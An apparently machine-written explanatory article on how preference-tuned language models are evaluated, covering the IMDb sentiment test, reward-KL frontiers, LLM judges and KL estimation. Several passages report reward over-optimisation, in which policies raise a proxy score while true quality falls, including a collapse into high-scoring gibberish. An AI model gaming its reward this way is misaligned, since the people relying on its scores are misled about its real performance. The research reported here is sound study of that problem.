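# Evaluating preference-tuned language models with a known reward classifier and with GPT-4 win rates

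## What problem do these two kinds of evaluation solve?

Preference tuning is the further training of a language model on pairs of answers, where someone has marked one answer in each pair as better. It is meant to bring the model's answers closer to the ones people like, and it comes late in building a chatbot or summariser, after the model has learned grammar and facts from a large body of text. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls standard tools.

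It is hard to tell whether preference tuning has worked, because nobody can write a formula for what people like. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the DPO method, made two substitute measures standard. In a toy task, a sentiment classifier counts as the true measure of quality. In realistic tasks, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 compares pairs of answers in place of human raters.

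### How preference tuning works

The pipeline goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of good answers, such as summaries written by people, so that it assigns those answers a higher probability. The resulting model serves as the reference policy. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term, and here it means the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

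Next the developers collect pairs. The model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Asking for a choice looks like a crude way to gather opinions, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent scores on a fine scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. (Their own labellers chose among four answers at a time, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt.)

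To turn choices into numbers, most methods assume that each answer has a hidden reward r, a number that says how good the answer is, and that the Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks A. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, since only the difference counts. This is a substantial assumption about people. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*. Real raters may not follow this pattern.

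RLHF uses the pairs to train a second network, the reward model. Developers often start from a copy of the fine-tuned model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its numbers, gives high probability to the raters' choices. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far each update moves the model.

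The score is only half of what PPO maximises. The full objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. The first term is the average reward of the answers that π gives. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. To compute it, draw answers from π, take for each the natural logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, and average. The result is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

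Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. A policy that gives the better answer 90% of the time raises the average reward by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the reference. The change is well worth making at β = 0.1, where the penalty for this divergence is 0.037, but not at β = 2, where the penalty is 0.74 and exceeds the gain in reward.

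The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. In the sentiment task of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the raters judged only style.

DPO has the same objective but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that β times the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy can serve as the reward. Training puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula for each pair and adjusts the policy to raise the resulting probability of the answer the rater chose. If β is 0.1, and the preferred answer has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy while the rejected one has become a tenth as likely, the implied rewards are 0.23 and −0.23. The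 formula then gives the rater's choice a probability of 61%, up from 50% at the start. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs. Training is therefore an ordinary classification problem on a fixed dataset, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.9 nats for N = 128. Rafailov and colleagues considered the method impractical even for moderate N because every query requires N answers, but it is a strong baseline for the other methods.

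### Why a high score proves little

Each of these methods optimises a proxy fitted to a limited number of human choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the danger with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed this effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, when they tuned models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised a range of policies against one reward model with increasing strength, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more of it the labellers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model gave higher scores to summaries the labellers liked less. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the measured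 reward still rises while the true reward falls.

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure that curve precisely but could not afford the human labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Collecting more preference data delays the point at which further optimization stops raising true reward, but only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a simplified model with normally distributed rewards to derive that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then support only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. The relationship also closely fitted their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model.

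A rising score from the reward model cannot show that the tuning worked. The true reward would show this, but nobody observes it outside synthetic experiments. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a true reward exists but provides no way to measure it.

The training loss is also a poor guide to quality. In supervised fine-tuning, it measures how much probability the model assigns to human-written text, and Stiennon and colleagues note that it doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing an unusual synonym. For summaries from their models tuned on human feedback, log probability under their supervised models was no better than chance at predicting which of two summaries labellers would prefer.

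DPO's loss at least comes from preferences, yet Zhang and Ranganath prove that it can fall without any rise in the rate at which people prefer the model's answers. The loss looks only at the pairs in the dataset. A change to the model can order those pairs better and at the same time make some bad answer, which appears in no pair, much more likely. (The objection does not carry over to every training loss. In their experiments with objectives that target the win rate directly, of which RLHF is one, a lower training loss did tend to go with a higher win rate.)

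Zhang and Ranganath also argue that, when only preference data are available, the win rate should replace the loss. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a rater prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed baseline. They require an evaluation to rank a preferred answer above a rejected one and to weight each answer by how often the model produces it. Only forms of the win rate meet both conditions. However, their theorem assumes that a rater is available, and finding one is the expensive part of the evaluation.

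### Word overlap and human raters

Before language models could judge text, researchers who wanted an automatic substitute for a human rater usually measured word overlap. ROUGE, the common measure for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference written by a person. BLEU does something similar for translation. Such measures can therefore give a low score to a good paraphrase and a high score to a summary that uses the reference's words to make a false claim.

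Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their labellers' preferences. On pairs of summaries from supervised models, ROUGE picked the labellers' favourite about 57% of the time. On pairs from the model tuned on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance, so ROUGE was uninformative on the texts that matter for evaluating preference tuning. ROUGE was also a poor target for optimization. When they selected summaries for high ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

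ROUGE has long remained in use because its scores, averaged over a system's whole output, correlate well with human judgement, as *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm et al., 2019) acknowledges. But the paper confirmed on 2,500 summaries that ROUGE scores hardly distinguished good summaries from bad ones of the same document.

Newer studies mostly support this. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 14 automatic metrics and a set of LLM-based evaluators on seven datasets and found that ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or even negatively with human judgement. The literature review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reports the same weakness when these metrics are used to score summaries of program code. One exception is *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, where ROUGE reached a correlation of 0.68 with human reviewers' grades,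 though on only 45 solutions. Legal problems of this kind come with a reference solution, and a good answer probably has to use many of the same terms. Chatbots also have to handle requests for things like relationship advice, which have no reference solution.

That leaves human raters, who are the obvious choice and the reference point for everything else. One problem is the time they need. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a coin flip with the usual 95% confidence takes roughly 400 comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to make one plain choice between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. At that pace, 400 comparisons take about 47 hours, and the result answers only one question about one pair of models. A researcher who wants to compare several training methods at several settings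 has to repeat this work many times.

Human evaluation costs more when it requires experts. Yang and colleagues collected 1,530 pairwise judgments and 1,539 rubric scores from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. They estimated the value of the lawyers' time at about $48,500, though much of the work was pro bono.

Human judgments are also prone to error. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves chose the best of four texts in their experiments, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, which would mean that the models had in effect fitted a habit of the labellers.

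### The two substitutes

A researcher who cannot observe the true reward can choose a reward and treat it as the true one. This is called a ground-truth reward. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, when they trained a classifier to separate positive from negative product reviews and used its output as the reward to maximise. Rafailov and colleagues did the same with film reviews in their controlled test of DPO. With a ground-truth reward, anyone can compute exactly how well a method did, but only at an artificial goal, which in these studies was making text sound positive.

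The other solution keeps the real task but replaces human raters with a language model, called an LLM judge. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between two answers for summaries and dialogue, and reported the win rates. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough ranges of $10 to $50 and hours of work per thousand items for an LLM judge, against $1,000 or more and several days for people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports measured costs of 8.3 cents per human label and about a tenth of a cent per GPT-5.2 label for the simpler job of marking hate speech in TikTok comments.

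An LLM judge measures the real goal, but inexactly. According to the review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), earlier comparisons found that LLM judges correlated with human opinion better than the older metrics did, but the correlations were still low to moderate and varied widely between judging methods.

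## How does the sentiment test with a known reward work?

In the sentiment test, a language model must write text with a positive tone. The ground-truth reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is positive. The classifier labels the training pairs in place of people and scores the tuned model's output.

### The mock sentiment task

The test goes back to the "mock sentiment task" that Ziegler and colleagues used as a controlled trial of their method. They trained the classifier on Amazon reviews and took its log odds as the reward:

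r = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the classifier's probability that the text is positive. A text at 50% has a reward of 0, one at 90% has 2.2 and one at 99% has 4.6. Log odds have no upper limit, so a policy can keep gaining reward by making an already positive text more positive.

The policy was a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It received a passage of 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and wrote 24 more. The classifier then scored the passage and its continuation together.

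A program also stood in for the human rater. For each query, it compared the continuations and always chose the one with the highest reward. Unlike human raters, it never hesitated or gave conflicting answers. The experiment measured how many of these choices a reward model needs before training on it works as well as training on the true reward. After 20,000 to 60,000 queries, PPO with the learned reward model came close to PPO with direct access to the classifier. Early in training, PPO sometimes improved faster with the learned model.

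In these experiments, two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during some later runs to bring the KL divergence close to a chosen target. If the KL divergence is 10% above the target, β rises by 1% at the next update, and if it is below the target, β falls. β never changes by more than 2% per update. The target was 8 nats in the experiment on the number of queries.

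### The version with film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues moved the task to film reviews from the website IMDb. They started from GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on reviews to obtain the reference policy. (Their main text describes this training as running until convergence, their appendix as one pass over a subset of the reviews.)

Rafailov and colleagues built the preference data from 25,000 openings of reviews, each 2 to 8 tokens long. The reference policy completed each opening four times, and an existing classifier, siebert/sentiment-roberta-large-english, scored the completions. Four completions form six possible pairs, and in each pair the completion with the higher probability of being positive counted as the preferred one. This produced 150,000 labelled pairs from 100,000 short texts without human labelling. They had first tried smaller default models,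 but found that the text was poor and the rewards were somewhat inaccurate.

The labels record only which text scored higher, so a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.80 is labeled the same way as a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.05. The gaps can be large. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set of IMDb pairs that came with scores. The average gap between the two texts in a pair was 3.9 in log odds, which means the odds of being positive were roughly 50 times higher for the preferred text.

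The labels also have no randomness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a slightly better text should win only slightly more than half the time, but here it wins every time. A reward model, or DPO's implied reward, can then keep lowering its training loss by spreading its scores further apart. As a result, β in a DPO run doesn't weigh KL divergence against reward on the classifier's own scale, and comparing DPO and PPO at the same β, such as 0.1, would make little sense. The comparison has to be based on how the trained policies behave.

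The sentiment test is unusually favourable to DPO in one respect, because the answers in its preference dataset come from the reference policy itself. DPO computes its implied reward relative to that policy, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that the method is sensitive to getting the policy wrong. In practice, the answers in a preference dataset may come from a different model, or from several. In Rafailov and colleagues' realistic tasks, the summaries came from a different, similarly trained model and the dialogue answers from an unknown one.

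They then trained policies with several methods:

- DPO, on the labelled pairs.
- PPO, on a reward model learned from the same pairs.
- PPO-GT, which is PPO with the classifier itself as the reward ("GT" stands for ground truth). They ran this in two implementations, one taken off the shelf and one with normalised rewards and further tuning.
- Preferred-FT, which is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completions alone.
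- Unlikelihood, which raises the probability of preferred completions and lowers that of rejected ones.

The test uses 22 training runs. Runs of the same method differ in how conservative the training is, or in some other way if the method has no setting for that. The PPO runs use KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and the DPO runs set β to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The Unlikelihood runs use four different weights on the penalty term, and the Preferred-FT runs differ only in their random seed.

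Every 100 training steps, they had each policy complete a set of test openings and recorded the average true reward and the average sequence-level KL divergence from the reference policy. The sequence-level divergence is the sum of the divergences at every token, so longer completions accumulate more of it. At 0.1 nats per token, a policy is 2.4 nats from the reference over 24 tokens and 6 nats over 60.

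### The best possible policy

Since the reward is known, the best possible policy is known too, at least as a formula. For a prompt x and a given β, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β makes the factor rise steeply with reward, which moves most of the probability to the answers with the highest reward, while a large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged.

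The proof takes only a few lines. For any policy π and a single prompt, one can rewrite the objective as

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β · ln Z does not depend on π, so training can't change it. The remaining KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum at π*. No policy that is as close to the reference model as π*, or closer, in KL divergence can have a higher average reward, because it would then also score higher on the objective.

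Take again the toy case of two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and let them be a positive and a negative kind of continuation. At β = 1, the positive kind gets a weight of 0.5 × e = 1.359 and the negative kind keeps its weight of 0.5. Dividing by the sum, 1.859, gives the positive kind a probability of 0.731, which is also the expected reward. The KL divergence is

0.731 · ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 · ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.111 nats

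Other values of β give other points:

| β | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.603 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

With the KL divergence on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis, these points form the best possible reward-KL frontier for this toy problem. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the reward by 0.15 and the divergence by 0.22 nats, while the last 0.018 of reward requires another 0.09 nats. The slope at each point equals β, so at β = 0.5, another 0.01 nats raises the reward by about 0.005. The curve ends at 0.693 nats, the natural logarithm of 2, where the policy writes only positive continuations and the reward is at its maximum.

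Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Ziegler and colleagues instead estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference policy, weighting each by exp(r/β), and taking the weighted average of their rewards. PPO was still well short of this estimate after two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap.

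The sampling method works only near the reference policy. If the optimal policy is 10 nats away, its continuations are typically around e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as they were under the reference policy. An experimenter would have to draw tens of thousands of samples for each prompt to see even a few of them. This was impractical for Ziegler and colleagues at larger divergences, so they could not compare their policies with the optimum there, although the policies' rewards kept rising.

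### Reading a frontier

In a real experiment, each checkpoint of each run is a point on a plot with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. One checkpoint is better than another if it has more reward at the same or lower KL divergence. A method's frontier consists of the checkpoints that none of its other checkpoints beat in this way. If one method's frontier lies above another's at every KL divergence, it gets more reward for the same divergence.

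A single reward figure doesn't allow this judgement. A policy with a reward of 0.88 looks better than one with 0.73, but in the toy problem both are optimal and differ only in β. Rafailov and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison: a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if it comes with a much higher KL divergence. (The KL divergence has weaknesses of its own as a yardstick for how much the text has changed.)

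A policy can also fall below the frontier. In the toy problem, this can happen if the positive kind consists of two texts that the reference policy writes with a probability of 0.25 each. The optimal policy at β = 1 raises both probabilities by the same factor, because the texts have the same reward. Another policy might also write positive text 73.1% of the time, but always the same one of the two texts. Its expected reward is still 0.731, but its KL divergence is 0.618 nats instead of 0.111. Most of that divergence comes from always choosing the same positive text, which doesn't increase the reward. An optimal policy with the same divergence would reach a reward of about 0.99.

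There are less obvious ways for training to increase divergence without improving the reward, such as changing the text's grammar or length along with its tone. The frontier measures how much reward is lost at a given divergence, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### DPO against PPO with the true reward

DPO had by far the best frontier in the test. Rafailov and colleagues report that it achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, above both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO-GT.

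The result against ordinary PPO has two possible explanations. The learned reward model may have scored some texts wrongly, or PPO may have maximised its reward poorly. The first explanation cannot apply to PPO-GT, which uses the classifier directly. PPO-GT also has more information than DPO, which is trained only on which of two texts scored higher.

DPO beat PPO-GT, even though PPO-GT was trained on the exact reward, because PPO did not find the policy that its objective defines as best. The vertical axis of the plot is the reward that PPO-GT was trained to maximise, and the horizontal axis is the quantity that its penalty holds down, so DPO can't have won by pursuing a better goal. If PPO-GT had fully solved its own problem, its policies would lie on the best possible frontier, and no other method could rise above them. The network had enough capacity to do better, since both methods trained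 the same model and DPO found better weights for it.

The earlier experiment by Ziegler and colleagues fits this interpretation. Their PPO also fell short of the estimated optimum on a known reward, and more training removed most of the shortfall.

Rafailov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation in their theoretical analysis. PPO learns from the scores of sampled answers, and whether a score is good depends on the score expected for that prompt. A positive review is unlikely after an opening such as "The worst film of", whatever the policy does. If training doesn't account for such differences between prompts, its updates become noisy. PPO usually trains an additional network to estimate the expected score, which is hard to do well. DPO avoids the problem because it compares two answers to the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

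This is plausible, but the frontier can't distinguish it from other causes, such as the choice of learning rate or too little training. Rafailov and colleagues modified the off-the-shelf implementation of PPO-GT to improve its performance, so the position of PPO's curve depended partly on how much work went into tuning it. The experiment shows that DPO optimised this objective better than these versions of PPO did, but leaves open whether it would also beat a better-tuned PPO.

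The comparison also doesn't show how good DPO was in absolute terms. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues did not plot an estimate of the optimum, so DPO's curve could be the highest of the six and still lie well below the best possible one.

### Later versions of the test

The IMDb task became a common first test for new preference-tuning methods. It needs only a small language model and a free classifier, and one of Lu and colleagues' training runs took about half an hour on four GPUs. Papers that report following the DPO set-up still change important parts of it.

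Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed a method, ODPO, that uses the size of the difference in true reward between two texts, which the labels leave out. ODPO requires the implied reward of the preferred text to exceed that of the rejected text by a margin that grows with this difference. They used a different classifier, based on the smaller network DistilBERT, and an unusual reward. A text that the classifier labels negative gets a reward equal to its probability of being positive, while a text labelled positive gets that probability plus 1. A text at 49% thus has a reward of 0.49 and one at 51% has a reward of 1.51. The added 1 doesn't change the order of any two texts, so DPO would learn from the same labels, but it changes the margins that ODPO uses.

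In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) kept GPT-2-large and the siebert classifier but drew two completions for each opening instead of four. Their method learns how much weight each token should have in the reward and in the KL penalty. As printed, their scoring formula would give a high score to confidently negative text, but this is probably a notation error. Lu and colleagues used the test to check loss functions that GPT-4 had proposed. They trained the small GPT-2, limited completions to 60 new tokens and averaged results over ten rounds of generation.

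| Study | Language model | Classifier | Reward used for labels or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | their own, trained on Amazon reviews | log odds |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large | siebert (RoBERTa-large) | order of the probabilities |
| Amini and colleagues | GPT-2-large | DistilBERT | probability, plus 1 if positive |
| Christopoulou and colleagues | GPT-2-large | siebert (RoBERTa-large) | order of the probabilities |
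| Lu and colleagues | GPT-2 | siebert (RoBERTa-large) | order in an existing dataset with log-odds scores |

Because of these differences, frontiers from different papers can't be compared directly. The choice between probability and log odds can even reverse the order of two policies. Suppose policy A always writes texts that the classifier rates 90% positive, while policy B writes texts rated 99.9% four times out of five and 30% otherwise. A has the higher average probability (0.90 against 0.86), but B has much higher average log odds (5.4 against 2.2) because the very high log odds of its near-certain texts raise the average.

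The scale of the reward also changes the optimal policy. At β = 1, the formula upweights a text rated 99.9% relative to one rated 50% by a factor of about 1.6 if the reward is the probability, and by a factor of 999 if it is the log odds. The labels for DPO are the same in both cases, but PPO with the true reward optimizes a very different objective.

The horizontal axes differ just as much. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues report rewards of around 0.8 at a KL divergence of only 0.4, whereas the lowest KL target Rafailov and colleagues set for PPO was 3 nats. Even within the ODPO experiments, the divergence was about ten times as large with 10,000 training pairs as with 7,500. Longer completions, a different reference policy or more training data can all widen the range of KL divergences.

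Comparisons within one paper are sounder because all methods share the same classifier and starting model, but they still depend on how the experimenters summarise the points. Amini and colleagues pooled the points from both methods and counted how many on the joint frontier came from each. ODPO produced 100% of the frontier points with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. This is good evidence that ODPO tends to do better than DPO here, but it doesn't show how much better, since a method would get 100% even if it were only slightly better everywhere.

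Christopoulou and colleagues emphasise that their method covers a much wider range of KL divergences than the alternatives. That gives a user more policies to choose from, but more divergence isn't an improvement in itself. Their stronger result is that a variant that takes its token weights from the reference model's internal activations reached higher rewards than DPO at moderate divergence.

Frontier plots can also leave out failed runs. Lu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of β and plotted frontiers for the six from 0.025 to 1, where training converged. In that range their new loss mostly earned more reward than DPO. At β = 0.01 the policy trained with the new loss got stuck writing mainly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15, and at 2.5 and 5 training broke down. They report these failures in their discussion of the method's limits, but the plotted curve alone doesn't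 show that the new loss works only in a limited range of settings.

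## What does a high score from the sentiment classifier leave out?

A reward-KL frontier measures success only by the classifier's score, so a method can have the best frontier even if people dislike its text. The plot also doesn't show how clean the training labels were, how readable the text is or how reliable the KL values are. Some of these omissions matter little when the aim is only to compare training methods, but others affect that comparison too.

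### Positive by whose standard?

Ziegler and colleagues compared their classifier with human judgment. They trained one model with PPO on the classifier's score and another on a reward model learned from 5,000 human choices. The labellers who made those choices were asked to pick the most positive and happy of four continuations, so both models nominally had the same goal. Each model then wrote two continuations for each of 1,024 book passages, and three labellers picked the best of the four. In 77% of cases, the majority preferred the model trained on human choices.

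The published samples suggest that one reason is that the classifier gave high scores to text that reads like a product review. It had learned from Amazon reviews, where positive text mostly praises a product. In one fantasy scene, the classifier-trained model continued with "I love this. I love this whole room," while the other model had two characters smile at each other. The labellers' instructions asked them to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat offensive content as strongly negative.

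With 1,024 passages, sampling error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the choice of passages can't explain the result. But the comparison covers a single model of each kind, and Ziegler and colleagues had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs, which they considered the largest source of error. The evaluation also used labellers from the company that had supplied the training data, so one model could have learned this group's habits. Ziegler and colleagues call such an evaluation "perilous". The 77% probably overstates how much the classifier's judgments differ from those of people in general. The difference may also be smaller for film reviews, which resemble the classifier's training data more than novels do.

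A defender of the sentiment test can accept these omissions, because comparing two training methods requires a goal that both methods share and a program can compute, but not one that anyone cares about. If DPO raises the classifier's score more efficiently than PPO does, that is a real difference between the methods whether or not readers enjoy the reviews.

I think this is right, but a ranking on one artificial goal is useful only if it also holds for other goals.

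The experimenter can check this by changing the reward. In their work on ODPO, Amini and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO on avoiding toxic text. With 8,000 and 9,000 training pairs, ODPO supplied every point on the joint frontier, but with 10,000 it supplied only 57% of them. Its advantage carried over to this second goal, though not equally at every data size.

### Labels without disagreement

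When two of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers judged the same four continuations for sentiment, they picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The sentiment test uses perfectly consistent labels, so it can't show which method works best when labels are inconsistent.

Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of label noise in a similar synthetic experiment, where a large reward model supplied the labels. In one version, the label always favored the answer with the higher reward. In the other, each label was drawn at random using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. If every pair had the same reward gap, a gap of about 0.68 would produce this rate.

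The pairs in the sentiment test are easier. The IMDb pairs that Lu and colleagues used have an average gap of 3.9 in log odds, and at that gap the same procedure would reverse only about 2% of labels. But if the reward is the probability instead of the log odds, no gap can exceed 1, so the procedure reverses at least 27% of labels. An experimenter who wants realistic noise has to decide how large a difference in sentiment people would notice, which can't be determined from the classifier.

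Noise did not change the main pattern in Aouad and colleagues' results, in which the best attainable reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit was somewhat looser, with the curve explaining 95% of the variance instead of 99% for the smallest reward model. This is reassuring only about random errors, which average out over many labels. If most labellers make the same error, such as rewarding copied sentences, more labels teach the model to copy more reliably.

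### Fluency and variety

The classifier scores only tone, so gibberish can score highly. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the mock sentiment task, the policy produced the same string for quite different passages, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The policy's average score was about 8 in log odds, or 99.97% positive. The text remained gibberish even when they added a bonus for randomness.

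Only the KL penalty protects against this. The reference policy almost never writes such strings, so a policy that often produces them has a very large KL divergence from it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore describe the penalty as part of the task.

But this is weak protection against a loss of variety. Suppose the reference policy uses a certain stock phrase in one continuation out of 20. A policy that writes only continuations with this phrase, and keeps their relative probabilities, has a divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, from the reference. That is within every KL target for PPO in the film-review test. If the classifier scores the phrase highly, using it everywhere can even improve a policy's position on the plot, because the frontier penalises a loss of variety only where the loss brings no reward.

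Staying close to the reference policy also does little to keep the content acceptable. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still favoured natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

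The frontier by itself supports only a claim about tone at a given distance from the reference policy. An experimenter can measure fluency and variety separately and report them alongside the frontier.

### Error in the KL axis

The KL divergence on the horizontal axis is an estimate. The plain method averages log-ratios over sampled completions. This is correct in expectation, but an estimate from a small sample can be far off or even negative, which a true KL divergence never is.

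Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the error on the IMDb task. They tuned a GPT-2 model with DPO, took 512 openings of reviews and drew 4,000 completions for each. This let them see how much an estimate varies when an experimenter draws only a few completions per opening:

| Method | 1 completion | 5 completions | 10 completions |
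|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of log-ratios | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Log-ratio plus correction term | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact divergence at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures are averages over all 512 openings, in nats, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The plain estimate for a single opening is much noisier, with a typical standard deviation of about 3.6 nats.

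John Schulman proposed the correction term in the second row, which many RLHF programs use. It adds the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the tuned policy's, minus one, so the estimate is never negative. The ratio becomes very large for negative reviews that the reference policy produced fairly often and the tuned policy almost never produces. If the reference policy gives such a review a probability of one in a thousand and the tuned policy one in ten million, the ratio is 10,000. One such completion among 512 raises the average by almost 20 nats. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing this ratio.

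The method in the last row, Rao-Blackwellization, reduces the noise without such risks. At each position in a sampled completion, it compares the two models' full probability distributions over the next token, while the plain method uses only the token that was sampled. This roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of completions would, and adds little computation.

On a frontier plot, these errors move points left or right. With the plain method and 512 openings, the error is about 2% of the divergence, far too small to explain a clear gap between two methods. It matters more when counting frontier points, as in the ODPO experiments, because a checkpoint whose divergence is underestimated by chance can displace a better one from the frontier. The plotted frontier therefore tends to look slightly better than the true one, and a method with more checkpoints has more chances to benefit.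 With the correction term and one completion per opening, the error would be large enough to change the order of many checkpoints.

Estimation error can also affect training, because reinforcement learning has to estimate how each update would change the KL penalty. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain method and 18 with the token-by-token method. Both groups used the same reward and the same learning algorithm, a relative of PPO, with a range of values for β. The token-by-token method accounted for 76% of the points on the joint frontier, and 95% of those below 5 nats.

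This is another possible reason PPO-GT did poorly against DPO. A noisy estimate of the penalty may have hurt PPO, whereas DPO needs no estimate because its loss contains the penalty implicitly. Amini and colleagues did not test PPO itself, so how much this contributed is unknown.

### Does a nat mean the same for every method?

A more basic objection is that methods use KL divergence differently, so equal divergence may not mean equal optimisation. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran an experiment similar to the sentiment test but with a much more complicated reward. Instead of a sentiment classifier, they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for answers to a broad range of instructions.

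The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold reward. They set the KL penalty to zero for most of the PPO runs.

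The gold reward first rose and then fell, and a simple curve described each method well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's reward set to zero, the curves are

Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

PPO: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

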